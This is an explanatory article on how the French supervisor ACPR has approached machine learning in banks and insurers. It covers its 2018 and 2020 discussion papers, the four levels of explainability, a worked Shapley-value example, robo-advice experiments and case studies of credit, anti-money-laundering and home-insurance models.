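# François Villeroy de Galhau and the ACPR's supervision of AI in banking and insurance

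## The ACPR, its chair and the 2018 discussion paper on AI

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) is the French supervisor of banks and insurers. France created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, by merging four bodies that had licensed and supervised the two industries separately. In 2013 it also became responsible for preventing and managing bank failures, which is the "resolution" in its name. It supervises 657 banking institutions and 660 insurance undertakings. It monitors their solvency, treatment of customers and defences against money laundering, with support from the Banque de France, the central bank.

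The ACPR may order a firm that falls short to comply by a set date. Before a firm can be penalised, the ACPR's Supervisory College must refer the case to a separate Sanctions Committee, and the firm can appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, according to the ACPR's *Disciplinary proceedings* page. The ACPR puts the maximum fine at €100 million, with a separate ceiling of 10% of turnover for breaches of the EU regulation on bank capital.

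Since 2014, the ACPR has supervised banks within the euro area's Single Supervisory Mechanism. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities supervise the "less significant" ones. The ACPR takes some decisions itself and sends the ECB proposals on others. National authorities still supervise insurers, under harmonised European rules.

The Governor of the Banque de France chairs the ACPR, or designates a deputy governor to do so. François Villeroy de Galhau became Governor in November 2015, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Statement by Pablo Hernández de Cos, BIS General Manager* (2026). His second six-year term began on 1 November 2021 (Assemblée nationale, 2026), but he did not finish it. The Banque de France's *Message de François Villeroy de Galhau* (2026) announced on 9 February that he would leave in early June to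 head the Fondation Apprentis d'Auteuil, a child-welfare charity. Emmanuel Moulin, a former head of the French Treasury, succeeded him on 2 June 2026, and the Banque de France (2026) confirmed that he also became chair of the ACPR. Moulin signed the ACPR's *Décision n° 2026-C-25 du 22 juin 2026* (2026) as its chair.

Denis Beau, the first deputy governor, has stood in for both men. In October 2018 the Banque de France (2018) published Villeroy de Galhau's decision appointing Beau to chair the College's restricted session, which handles the most important individual cases, and to represent him in the sub-colleges for banking and insurance. The Banque de France still lists Beau as the Governor's representative in the chair. ACPR staff wrote the discussion papers on AI, which were published for comment and are not binding on firms.

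### Machine learning and the three lines of control

The AI that concerned the ACPR in 2018 was machine learning, a family of methods that derive a predictive model from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The algorithm is the procedure that learns from the data, and the model is the result that the firm uses. For example, a lender might feed an algorithm the records of past loans, including which borrowers defaulted. The algorithm looks for relations between income, debts and default, and produces a model that scores each new applicant. Nobody at the bank has written down why one applicant ranks above another, and the ranking may be hard to explain afterwards if the model is complicated. This is especially true of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that works best on images and speech.

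Financial firms check their own work through three lines of control, which the ACPR calls levels 1, 2 and 3. Operating staff carry out the first checks, compliance or risk teams the second, and internal auditors, who must be independent of the people they inspect, the third. Much of the ACPR's thinking about AI concerns where a learning system belongs among these levels and who is competent to examine it.

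### The task force and what it found

In March 2018 the ACPR published surveys of the digital transformation of French banks and insurers. AI was the main element in up to 30% of projects at financial institutions, and more than half of the projects in development used it in some way. The same month the ACPR set up a task force on AI, which Villeroy de Galhau had announced in a speech at the Paris Fintech Forum. Its members came from more than 30 institutions, answered three questionnaires and met four times, according to La Revue de l’ACPR’s *Publication du document de réflexion de l’ACPR sur l’impact de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2019).

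Two members of the ACPR's fintech and innovation unit, Fliche and Yang (2018), wrote up the results in *Intelligence artificielle*. They drew on answers from large banks and insurers such as BNP Paribas, Société Générale, AXA and Allianz, young firms such as the online lender Younited Credit, and the industry's federations. The markets regulator (AMF), the data protection authority (CNIL), the financial intelligence unit (Tracfin) and the Treasury were also members of the group. The list of members includes no consumer association, and most of what the paper reports about the use of AI comes from the firms' own accounts. Villeroy de Galhau's part in the publication was a statement in the press release, the ACPR's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), that by supporting "controlled development" the authority was helping to make finance "even safer, more innovative and more reliable".

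Fliche and Yang first narrowed the term "artificial intelligence", which people use for anything from the imitation of human thought to software that copies figures from one form to another. They kept only programs with at least some capacity to learn on their own because, they said, technical progress was then coming mainly from machine learning. This excluded robotic process automation, the tools that repeat fixed clerical tasks. The choice also suits a supervisor, because a learning system, unlike a fixed script, can pick up relations that nobody programmed into it.

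Fliche and Yang's main finding about adoption was that it was uneven. Chatbots, the automatic reading of emails and fraud detection were well advanced, banks were ahead of insurers, and most applications relied on fairly simple learning algorithms. According to the ACPR's English summary, *Artificial intelligence*, development was often slower in "the processes that a supervisor would tend to consider to be most sensitive". These included credit scoring, financial advice and the steps by which a customer takes out a product. Fliche and Yang did not expect AI in such activities before 2020.

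The 2018 discussion paper reports that some lenders said they already used AI for scoring. Others had built a model but were holding it back while they made it easier to read and explain, to ensure that it complied with the rules. Machine-learning models had considerable appeal because they can use data from outside the bank, such as payment records held by large utility or telephone companies, to score people with little or no banking history.

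The ACPR's inspectors had also found machine learning in the internal models that firms use to calculate the capital they must hold. Insurers used it there because classical actuarial methods could not handle so much data. Some used decision trees, which reach a result through a chain of yes-or-no questions, to simulate management's future decisions, which affect the value of life insurance commitments. The inspectors compared the trees with management's past decisions and asked whether the behaviour they produced in extreme scenarios was plausible and prudent. They recommended simple, robust algorithms because the board has to approve the model and should therefore be able to understand it. Sensitive processes were thus already less free of AI than the headline finding implied.

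### The risks

Bias came first on Fliche and Yang's list. A model can discriminate openly, through a variable such as gender, or implicitly, when several seemingly harmless variables combine to the same effect. Their example was the *département*, the administrative district where an applicant lives. A model that uses it may give lower scores to loan applicants from poor districts, and so deepen the inequality already in its data. Models that rely on past behaviour also work less well for young customers, who have little history. To find implicit bias, Fliche and Yang proposed that someone who knows the business should examine the results and compare them with those from a model that uses the discriminatory variables outright.

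A firm needs the sensitive data to make that comparison, but the older practice was to leave it out. ACPR staff have since become more critical of that practice. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) judged it largely obsolete, because an AI model can rebuild the missing information from variables that correlate with it. A lender that deletes gender or origin from its files has therefore not shown that its model ignores them. The 2026 paper is also a discussion paper and disclaims any official position.

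Fliche and Yang thought that AI created no new security weaknesses but could worsen existing ones, for instance by multiplying connections between a bank and its cloud providers. Their own examples go further, since they include two attacks that make little sense against a program that does not learn. An attacker can flood a model with false data to skew what it learns, or alter an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice but a recognition system would misread it. For the second attack, they cited a case in which Google's software took a turtle for a rifle. They also expected criminals to use AI to personalise phishing and imitate voices.

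A third concern was dependence on a few technology companies, most of them from outside Europe. Amazon held 40% of the world cloud market at the time, and Microsoft, IBM and Google together held another 23%. Fliche and Yang feared high prices, one-sided contracts and obstacles to inspection, but they ranked highest the danger that algorithms would become so sophisticated that only the supplier could reproduce or even explain them. French firms that fell behind would then buy foreign systems, which would increase the suppliers' lead. Dependence also created a legal problem, because the American Cloud Act of March 2018 gave US authorities access to data on US providers' servers, in apparent conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts such transfers.

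The last group of risks extended beyond any single firm. If trading programs use similar variables, they tend to converge on the same strategy and buy or sell in large quantities at the same time, which makes market swings larger. Programs that react alike are also easier for an attacker to manipulate. And many algorithms had been trained only on data from ordinary years, so they might make the next crisis worse. In 2018 these risks were hypothetical. *Artificial intelligence challenges for the financial system* (Brousse, Fliche and colleagues, 2024) repeated most of the list, including volatility, market concentration and cyberattacks, and still found the effects hard to quantify.

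### Questions for now and questions for later

Fliche and Yang sorted the supervisor's problems by how soon they would arise. Governance, reliability and explainability could not wait.

The 2018 discussion paper defined governance as a firm's arrangements for deciding what an algorithm is for and keeping it to that purpose. According to the paper, there was no reason to question the aims of existing regulation, such as controlling risk and protecting customers. It proposed extending "privacy by design", an idea from data protection law, to financial regulation. Firms would then build the aims of financial regulation into a system from the first stage of its design. Some existing procedures would still become harder to apply. When a bank changes its internal model, it has to follow a policy on model changes, and supervisors have rules for validating the result. A self-learning algorithm that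 keeps adjusting its estimate of how likely borrowers are to default could be changing the model all the time, making it unclear when the bank has to come back for validation.

The task force disagreed about what should follow. Some participants asked for a code of good conduct, or even of ethics, for banking and insurance, with practical examples. Others thought a code would be premature because the industry as a whole had too little experience of AI. Fliche and Yang accepted that early rules might block useful applications, but they also thought it important for practical work on governance to keep pace with adoption. They settled on "technology-neutral" aims. Under this approach, the law states what a firm must achieve, such as a sound assessment of a borrower, and the same duty applies whether a clerk or a model makes the assessment. This avoided tying rules to techniques that were changing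 quickly. It gave little help, though, to lenders that had a scoring model ready to use and agreed with the aim but needed to know how much explanation would satisfy it.

Reliability begins with data. The firms described fairly cautious habits here, and almost none of them used information from social networks. To check the algorithms themselves, they were considering several methods:

- asking experts to approve the variables and strike out those that were useless or likely to cause bias;
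- running a safer, more traditional process in parallel on part of the test data;
- passing a benchmark dataset through the model at regular intervals, to see whether its results were still relevant and free of discrimination;
- building tools to measure drift, the change in a model's accuracy or behaviour as new data move away from the data it learned from.

There was no agreed way of testing yet. Fliche and Yang also raised the question of keeping old versions of systems that continue to learn, since without them nobody can establish how well an algorithm was performing on the day it refused a particular loan. They warned that having a person review the results, as some firms planned, was no substitute for explanation and testing.

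In the paper, Fliche and Yang gave two reasons for explainability, the extent to which a person can be told how a model works and why it gave a certain result. First, a firm needs it to connect the statistics inside a model with the purposes the firm set beforehand. Second, customer protection law requires it in some cases. An insurer that recommends a policy must give reasons for the advice, and a lender must show that it assessed the borrower's ability to repay. Fliche and Yang concluded that a firm must be able to explain the algorithm's general mechanisms and criteria and, for any single decision, the elements that determined its outcome. The ACPR's 2020 method divided explanation more finely, into four levels.

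Compliance departments wanted to use AI to do their checks. The French order of 3 November 2014 on internal control does not forbid this, but its drafters had human controllers in mind for all three lines. Fliche and Yang thought it difficult to exclude algorithms on principle from work that algorithms might do better than people and on a larger scale. They instead asked firms to work out which checks should stay with people.

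The medium-term questions concerned the structure of the market. Large cloud companies collect data that improve their algorithms, and the better algorithms attract more clients. Many of the surveyed firms were considering buying AI "as a service". Outsourcing rules assume that a bank can instruct and inspect its subcontractor, but Fliche and Yang questioned how long this would remain true when the subcontractor is far more powerful and understands the technology far better. The European Banking Authority had already suggested one remedy, which was for several institutions to audit a big cloud provider together. At the same time, the market might fragment as more small firms specialised in particular services. Supervisors would then have to deal with a more varied set of firms, and some of the risk would lie with suppliers and in the links between companies.

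Some participating firms suggested developing algorithms together, for example to detect money laundering, with shared arrangements for updating them and keeping their rules secret. They reasoned that if only a few banks become much better at detection, launderers may just move to the banks that are worst at it, and the total amount of laundering will not fall. Fliche and Yang saw the benefit, but they also saw a conflict with a basic principle of supervision, which is that each firm alone decides how to manage its risks and is held responsible for those decisions. With a common model, it would be harder to say which bank should answer for a case that the model missed.

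### What the consultation brought back

The ACPR invited comments until the end of February 2019 and published its analysis, *Artificial intelligence* (2019), that June. The analysis covers 36 written responses from banks, insurers, fintech firms, professional associations, technology providers, consultancies and foreign central banks. The respondents were few and self-selected, and the analysis uses "most" or "a few" instead of counts, so it is better evidence of which positions existed than of how widely the industry held them.

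Most respondents agreed with the paper on bias. A very small number replied that bias hardly mattered as long as the technology helped firms score customers and assess risks better, a view the ACPR called "partial and risky over the medium term".

Respondents were more deeply divided over explainability. Considering the same use of the same family of algorithms, some said firms could explain them, while others said a full explanation would never be possible. The first group wanted to develop tools for this. Respondents named several, including LIME, which explains a single prediction by approximating the model around that case. The second group would give up on explanation in ordinary language, and proposed educating the people concerned and using statistics to prove that the new models gave better results than the old ones.

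The disagreement may have been partly about words, since the ACPR noted that no response attempted to define explainability, which can have a statistical or an everyday meaning. A lower default rate across a whole portfolio may reassure a risk manager, and perhaps a supervisor of capital. But however explainability is defined, that rate does not explain why a particular applicant was refused, or supply the reasons that an insurance adviser owes a client. Fliche and Yang had already asked for explanations of individual decisions to meet those duties.

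Respondents also disagreed about control. Some thought algorithms could take over all three lines, some thought they never would, and others would allow them in the first two but keep internal audit for people.

Most respondents opposed new regulation. They were open to a text of recommendations, or to more precise wording in existing rules that affected the use of AI, but were very vague about which rules needed it. When the ACPR asked whether financial regulation was holding back any business model that used AI, few replied, and the only text they named was the GDPR, which the ACPR does not enforce. They seem to have been resisting possible future rules rather than existing ones. They wanted the ACPR to work with universities, follow the market, recruit AI specialists and develop audit tests.

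Some asked for a regulatory sandbox, in which a supervisor lets chosen firms try out a product, often under lighter rules. The ACPR declined, objecting that the term covered radically different schemes in the countries that had adopted it and that the proposal went well beyond the scope of a paper about AI. It also held that France's proportional approach, which adapts requirements to each firm, was enough at that stage to handle new companies. It remained willing to experiment where no exemption from the rules was needed, citing the "exploratory workshops" on AI it had already started with financial institutions.

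## The 2020 method for evaluating and explaining algorithms

A second staff paper, based on the exploratory workshops, followed in June 2020. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) proposed that firms judge a machine-learning algorithm by four criteria: appropriate data management, performance, stability and explainability. Like the 2018 paper, it invited comments and was not binding. Most of its new ideas concerned explainability, which respondents had debated in 2019 without defining it.

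### The four criteria

Data management covers what a firm does with data from collection to final decision. The firm should document the data it uses to train and test a model, any preparation of that data, such as removing protected variables, and any correction to the model's output. This record should be as thorough as the one for the source code, so that someone can check for bias and legal compliance.

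For firms that use machine learning, rules specific to finance can be harder to meet than privacy law. European law requires insurance distributors to act in their customers' best interests. An insurer that uses machine learning to target a marketing campaign is therefore allowed to select people based on their need for the cover, but not on their ability to afford it. Estimating need is much harder for an algorithm than for a person, so the insurer has to feed in more data, which may contain hidden correlations with wealth. Dupont and colleagues found that French firms were at an early stage in detecting such biases and went no further than they had with older statistical methods.

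An algorithm's performance can be measured by how well it predicts or by how much it benefits the business. The AUC, a predictive measure, is the probability that a credit model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Business measures need more care, because an insurer that tunes a sales algorithm to maximise revenue may introduce the conflict of interest that regulation is meant to prevent.

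Stability means that a model keeps behaving consistently. Drift threatens it when the people applying for loans change, so firms should check the incoming data for structural changes before they examine the model. A model may also generalise poorly, doing well in tests but badly on real applicants, because test data almost always differ from the data used in production. Firms usually retrain a model to correct drift, but the new version may give a different answer to the same application. Fliche and Yang had already raised this problem, and the 2020 paper proposed archiving every version used in production to address it.

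The consultation on the paper drew 26 written responses from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and research institutes. Dupont (2020) analysed them that December in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*. An archived model is of little use without the applicant's data, and one respondent pointed out that the GDPR limits how long a firm may keep personal data, even though the firm needs them to explain an individual decision later. A software supplier reported that several of its banking clients systematically retrained their models on entirely new data, whether or not anything had drifted.

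Dupont and colleagues compared the four criteria to the points of a compass, because a firm usually cannot maximise all of them at once. A complex model often predicts better than a simple one but is harder to explain. Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date but makes its decisions harder to reproduce. The appendix on technical choices adds that a model's size and structure matter more for explainability than its type. A random forest that combines the results of thousands of decision trees is typically harder to understand than a neural network with a dozen neurons. A firm therefore cannot satisfy the fourth criterion just by choosing a type of algorithm with a reputation for clarity.

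### Four levels of explanation

The 2020 paper measures the depth of an explanation on a scale of four levels.

| Level | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | How does the algorithm work, and what is it for? | Its outputs for given inputs, or an information sheet on the algorithm, model and data |
| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | A simplified version of findings from levels 3 and 4, possibly with a counterfactual, or reasons the model has learned to produce |
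| 3. Approximation | How does the algorithm work, as far as one can infer? | Explanatory methods applied to the model, and analysis of the structure of the algorithm, model and data |
| 4. Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Line-by-line review of the code, full analysis of the datasets, and examination of the model and its parameters |

Each level describes an explanation, not the model being explained. A bank can explain a decision tree at level 1 by stating that it is a decision tree and listing its variables, or at level 4 by setting out every branch. The level 1 explanation may be the right one when the bank must not disclose the details.

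A hypothetical loan refusal shows how the levels differ. Suppose a lender's score depends on two variables: D, the percentage of an applicant's income that would go to debt repayments, including those on the new loan, and M, the number of payments missed in the past year.

Score = 90 − D − 5M − 0.5 × D × M

The last term makes a missed payment count for more when the applicant has heavy debts. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 40. An applicant with D = 40 and M = 1 scores 90 − 40 − 5 − 20 = 25, so the lender turns her down.

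At level 1, a refused loan applicant learns that a statistical model scores applicants on their repayments and missed payments, and that the lender requires a minimum score. This explanation applies to every applicant, so she does not learn why she was refused.

Level 3 is easier to explain next because level 2 usually borrows from it. Suppose an analyst can submit applications to the model but cannot see the formula. The analyst can calculate Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to find out what drove the refusal. The analyst picks a reference applicant, here one with D = 20 and M = 0, who scores 70, replaces the reference values with the refused applicant's, one at a time, in each possible order, and averages each variable's effect.

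| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 70 to 50: −20 | 50 to 25: −25 |
| Missed payment first | 55 to 25: −30 | 70 to 55: −15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −25 | −20 |

The two values add up to −45, the whole gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. SHAP, the best-known tool of this kind, applies the same principle to larger models. Ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, compared with two ways for two variables, so SHAP often has to approximate the values.

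The result also depends on the reference. If the analyst starts from an applicant with D = 30 instead of 20, debt accounts for −12.5 points and the missed payment for −22.5. The missed payment becomes the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the decision are unchanged. SHAP normally averages over a sample of reference cases, which makes the choice of reference less arbitrary, but the analyst still has to choose the sample.

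For level 2, the lender explains this in terms the applicant can use. It might tell her that her repayments would be too high for her income and that a recent missed payment counted against her. It could add a counterfactual, the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision. For example, if repayments had taken 30% of her income instead of 40%, she would have scored 40 and received the loan. Dupont and colleagues favoured counterfactuals that a customer can act on. Here that means one based on her repayments, which she can lower by asking for a smaller loan, rather than on the missed payment, which she cannot undo.

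They also described counterfactuals as the only explanatory methods that involve causal relations. This is true in the narrow sense that a different application would have caused a different decision. But the counterfactual does not establish that a smaller loan would make the applicant more likely to repay.

At level 4, a reviewer reads the code, examines the data behind the weights, rebuilds the model and checks that the rebuilt version also gives 25. This could reveal, for example, that a programmer had typed 0.5 where the lender meant 0.05. The Shapley values and the counterfactual would not have exposed the mistake, because they explain the model as it was coded.

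Replication is difficult in practice. According to the appendix, replication aims to reproduce a model's behaviour because fully understanding the inner workings of a deep neural network may be impossible. Even a simple regression relies on outside software libraries, which are hard to review if open-source and impossible to review if closed-source. Some firms had nevertheless written the same algorithm in up to three programming languages to check the versions against each other.

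Some respondents to the consultation thought level 4 was unattainable and closer to quality assurance than to explanation. Many also had trouble distinguishing level 2 from level 3, since a justification often simplifies an approximation. This overlap matters for customers because the simple reasons they receive cannot be more accurate than the analysis they are based on.

### Choosing the level

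The level of explanation depends on who receives it and on the risk that AI brings to the process. Dupont and colleagues illustrated this with four uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation offer on an insurance claim | Customer | Internal control | Auditor | |
| Prefilled insurance quote | | Customer | Internal control or internal audit | |
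| Alert on assets to be frozen | Compliance analyst | Internal control | Auditor | |
| Calculation of solvency margins | | Board and management | | Validation team |

A customer who receives a prefilled quote gets a level 2 explanation because the law entitles people to know why an insurer is offering them a product. Internal control needs level 3 to look for discrimination and misleading information. For frozen assets, the analyst needs only level 1 if he or she examines each alert the same way as before, because the algorithm then adds no risk to that step. An auditor needs level 3 to judge whether the algorithm misses cases. The team that validates a solvency model needs level 4 because an error could misstate the capital that protects a firm from failure, while the board needs only a justification it can follow.

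Respondents proposed few changes to the level, and all of them would have raised it. One respondent wanted level 3 for the compliance analyst, who could then concentrate on the variables behind each alert. Another wanted level 4 because of the risk of discrimination. One respondent argued that a customer unhappy with a compensation offer would also want to know the reason for the amount, which requires level 2.

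The table has no row for a refused borrower, although the workshops covered credit scoring. The reasoning behind the quote example suggests at least level 2 for such a borrower, and one respondent proposed level 2 or 3 as the default for all consumers. Respondents were less enthusiastic about counterfactuals. Some lenders do not disclose what goes into their scores, because applicants might falsify the information they declare. Another respondent, however, thought counterfactuals would protect trade secrets, since they reveal only a small part of the model.

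### Explaining models from the outside

Most methods for levels 2 and 3 are applied after a model has been trained. None of the respondents used techniques that build explanations into the model during training. Besides SHAP and LIME, they mentioned partial dependence plots, which show the average effect of one variable on the predictions, and global surrogates, which are simple models trained to imitate complicated ones. A trade association reported that its members used relatively few such methods in production.

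Several respondents doubted that LIME was reliable except on trivial models. Several also complained that some methods rely on highly improbable data, or give radically different explanations for two almost identical cases. They wanted firms to test the stability of explanations as well as of the model.

LIME and SHAP both work by altering a model's inputs and observing its outputs. The 2020 paper warns that, as researchers had shown, someone could build a discriminatory model for which both tools give reassuring explanations. An auditor who relied on these tools alone at level 3 could therefore clear such a model.

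The ACPR tried out such methods in the summer of 2021 at a "tech sprint", a short competition. BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Credit volunteered models that predict the risk on consumer loans, and 12 teams had to explain them, according to the ACPR (2021). The teams could only submit applicants' details and receive risk estimates, without seeing the models or the training data, according to *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022). The nine models had between 7 and 322 variables. Each team had to explain individual predictions and the model's overall behaviour, and could earn a bonus by assessing fairness. The organisers excluded accuracy and soundness from the task.

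SHAP was the most prominent method. It was easy to apply and produced intuitive charts, but it took a lot of computing time. Many teams trained global surrogates, partly because they could not tell what kind of model they were facing. Dupont concluded that inferring the algorithm from outside was "extremely difficult". How hard a model was to explain depended more on its number of variables than on its type, and random forests were sometimes as hard to explain as more complex combinations of models. This supports the claim in the 2020 paper that an algorithm's type is a poor guide to its explainability.

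As a further test, the organisers included two models that differed only in their training data. One had learned from a sample with extra defaults by borrowers who had no previous banking incidents. Past incidents carried less weight in that model, which was a clue, but identifying the difference proved too hard in the time available. Few teams attempted the fairness question. The results are discouraging for finding bias by querying a hidden model, although each session lasted only two days and a real inspection would allow more time and usually more access.

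The sprint is weaker evidence on whether the explanations were correct. Teams had five minutes to present to a jury of executives from the ACPR and the Banque de France, who considered technical achievement, innovation, presentation and usefulness for regulation and business. The published criteria did not include a measured score for how closely an explanation matched the model. A short presentation also gives an advantage to explanations that tell a good story. One respondent to the consultation had warned that such explanations are the most persuasive, even at the expense of accuracy.

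### Whether explanations help customers

Jonaityte (2026) observes in *Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* that policy debates often assume more transparency will raise trust and improve results for consumers. The legal duty to give reasons for insurance advice rests on a similar assumption. In life insurance, a common form of saving in France, the reasons must relate the contract to the client's situation, even when the advice comes from an automated robo-adviser.

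Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, tested whether such explanations help. Bertrand, a doctoral student at Télécom Paris, worked with the ACPR's fintech unit to build a simplified robo-adviser called Robex. It asked participants about their finances and goals, then recommended one of five fictitious contracts of varying risk. One version gave sound advice, developed with experts, while the other recommended contracts that were too risky or too cautious for the participant.

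The experiment had 256 paid participants, most of them financial novices, in eight groups of 32. Each group received either good or bad advice, with either no explanation or one of three kinds: a chart linking the client's characteristics to the recommended risk, a chart in which the client could change some answers and see the effect, or the same information presented as a text-message conversation. Participants then decided whether the proposal suited them. They also answered questions testing their understanding, including one about how risky the contract was on a scale of 1 to 5, according to Bertrand (2023) in *Quel degré de contrôle*.

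The explanations did not significantly improve understanding, and people were no better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The conversational version increased trust in wrong recommendations. People with less education understood the bad proposals less well but were more inclined to accept them, according to the ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023). Groups of 32 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and some of the effects Bertrand reported were significant only at a looser threshold than usual. No participant had real savings at stake.

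*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a larger trial that avoided those last problems. It was run with a leading French robo-adviser whose clients were opening life insurance contracts with their own money. For 2,291 of the 4,645 contracts, chosen at random, clients saw a chart of the factors behind the recommended level of risk. For the other 2,354, they saw only the recommendation. The two groups accepted the advice at statistically indistinguishable rates. People on their first visit or using a phone were more likely to accept it, whether or not they saw the chart.

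Inaccuracy in the explanation cannot account for this result, because the chart came directly from the firm's own scoring rules, without SHAP or a surrogate model. But the chart was less personal than a level-2 explanation of an individual case, because it showed what was typical of clients with the same risk score, not how this client's own answers had produced the score. Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure of success, since a good explanation should make people more willing to reject unsuitable advice. Robex tested this by including bad advice, and explanations did not help there either.

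Both experiments concerned savers who were free to ignore a recommendation. A borrower cannot ignore a refusal, and needs an explanation to correct an error, contest the decision or make a better application. The invented applicant could act on the 30% figure even if she never understood the model. Bertrand pointed out that explanations also leave a written record, which supervisors can use to check the firms that give the advice.

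## The trials with banks and insurers, and the rules for human control and audit

Dupont and colleagues based their method on workshops that the ACPR held with volunteer firms from March 2019 to May 2020. Each firm presented an algorithm and the problems of explanation and governance it raised. In the main workshops, data scientists from both sides then went through the firm's source code and models together. The ACPR had stated in its call for applications that the work would have no link to its supervisory procedures, and the published accounts are anonymous and do not evaluate the algorithms. Firms could therefore show unfinished systems at little risk, but the results they reported are not supervisory findings.

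When the ACPR published the paper in June 2020, Villeroy de Galhau said in the press release that it was "suggesting clear principles for the development of AI". Staff drew up the principles.

Two workshops dealt with money laundering and sanctions, two with credit and one with home insurance. The ACPR had meant the credit workshops to cover internal models, but the candidates proposed lending models instead. The two kinds of model are related, because banks can also use credit scores to sort loans into the risk classes that determine how much capital they must hold.

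### One payment, two designs

Screening software compares payment messages with a sanctions list and raises an alert when a customer sends money to someone whose name resembles one on the list. Before AI, a first-line analyst at the first bank checked every alert against a decision matrix and passed those it could not settle to a second line. The second line could release the payment, reject it or ask the authority in charge of asset freezes whether the recipient merely shared a name with the listed person.

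The bank added a neural network between the software and the analysts. The network used parts of the address, the free text of the message and how similar the names sounded to send the riskiest alerts straight to the second line. All other alerts went to the first line as before. First-line work fell by about 10%, while second-line work rose slightly. The project was still experimental.

This network cannot cancel an alert. If it scores a genuine match too low, an analyst still checks the payment, only later. Evaluating the network in a year's time is a harder problem, because first-line analysts no longer give their own verdict on the alerts that bypass them. The bank therefore had them keep labelling transactions in parallel, which also produced new training data. It also had to keep enough first-line capacity to handle every alert if the network failed, because the law requires banks to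 actually freeze assets, not just to make an effort to do so.

The second bank used machine learning to find suspicious transactions that it might have to report to Tracfin. Its existing software scored each transaction by fixed rules and sent those above one threshold to branch staff and those above a higher threshold to the second line. A payment that matched no sanctions list and broke no rule went unnoticed, even if it formed part of an odd pattern.

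To catch such payments, the bank trained a model on equal numbers of validated alerts that staff had raised by hand and alerts from the software. Many of the manual alerts had a rule score of zero, so the model could learn from suspicions that the rules had missed. It also considers the customer's assets, products and years with the bank. The model examines all transactions and sends its own alerts directly to the second line, but only if the rules have raised none about that customer in the previous three months.

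An unusual payment now has a second chance of being noticed. The share of alerts that led to a report to Tracfin doubled. The three-month condition presumably spares analysts from looking at the same customer twice, but if the rules flag a customer in January and an analyst clears the case, the model cannot flag that customer in February, even for a different pattern.

Missed cases are much harder to find in this second design because they are among the unflagged payments, which nobody reviews. At the first bank, the network only sorts payments that the software has already flagged, and a person reviews them all. The second bank's AI team said that any sample with enough missed cases would be too large to label. To use an invented figure, if one unflagged payment in 100,000 were suspicious, staff would have to read about five million payments to find 50.

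The bank could have lowered the alert threshold or had staff review the highest-scoring payments below it. Either would probably have overloaded the staff, and would have caught only suspicious payments that scored just below the threshold, not those the model scored as harmless. The doubled reporting rate does not measure what the model missed, because it counts only transactions that raised an alert.

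### Credit and home insurance

A banking group presented three models for scoring business loans, used-vehicle loans and household-equipment loans. The household-equipment model had to support a decision within five minutes. The group used gradient tree boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Fixed rules, such as those on age and excessive debt, applied first and took precedence over the score. An employee could then overturn an approval or a refusal.

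The credit team sent its documentation and all of its code to a separate validation team, which reran the training and tests. At least where the score also fed an internal capital model, the group's risk committee had to approve the strategy, and the file went to the ECB if the rules required it.

The group measured the benefit with the Gini score, which is twice the AUC minus one. It runs from 0 for a random ranking of borrowers to 1 for a perfect one. The household model gained only a few percentage points over its predecessor, while some models that had been poor at telling good borrowers from bad gained up to 23 points. Most redesigned models reached the group's minimum score, except for some categories of borrower, such as younger people.

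None of the three models was in production yet. The designers and monitoring teams received SHAP explanations. The employees who could overturn a refusal were to receive explanations only later, although they arguably needed them most. The group was also considering counterfactual explanations, but some of the decision trees split applicants at thresholds such as 23.5 years of age, which are hard to present as sensible reasons.

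A consulting firm brought a more cautious design for estimating how likely an existing borrower is to default. Its platform starts with a logistic regression, a traditional model that combines weighted variables. It then trains hundreds of more complex models and looks for groups of borrowers whom the regression misjudges. In the case studied, 20% of the borrowers accounted for 80% of the prediction error. A risk expert turns these findings into a few readable rules. The bank uses only the regression and the rules, not the complex models. The Gini score typically rose by about 5%. An account manager can see what drove the regression's score and which rule, if any, changed it. The client bank's risk and compliance departments remain responsible for validating the result.

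The home insurance model was already in production. For customers who already held another policy, such as car insurance, it prefilled a home insurance quote by predicting whether they lived in a house or a flat, whether they owned or rented it, how many rooms it had, whether they would want cover for valuables, and when the home was built. Each prediction was used as an input to the next. The insurer reported 90% accuracy for the first three, allowing an error of one room. The model's inputs also included average household income in the neighbourhood, which is one way wealth can influence a sales process meant to be based on the customer's needs.

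The compliance department approved the system by checking that the quotes were consistent with the needs customers had expressed. The insurer did not think it important to explain individual predictions to customers and instead used a pop-up window to ask them to check the details. This falls short of the level 2 explanation that Dupont and colleagues proposed for customers who receive prefilled quotes.

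Asking customers to check the form is also a weak safeguard if they tend to accept what is already filled in. The insurer at first ticked the valuables option on every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. Many customers therefore seem to read the form, but it is unclear how many of the other 40% wanted the cover. The insurer then let the model decide when to tick the box. If a customer fails to correct a wrong prediction, it becomes a false declaration, which could lead to a dispute over a later claim.

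### Launching, changing and outsourcing a model

Dupont and colleagues drew governance recommendations from these cases. Technical specialists, business experts and the relevant committees should all help validate a model before launch, and the people who use its output should not also design or monitor it. After launch, the firm needs tools to track measures of the model's behaviour, such as the number of alerts it sends to the second line and the share that prove false. The first bank planned a formal validation every year and after each significant change. But a learning model needs checking so often that initial approval and later review start to become hard to distinguish.

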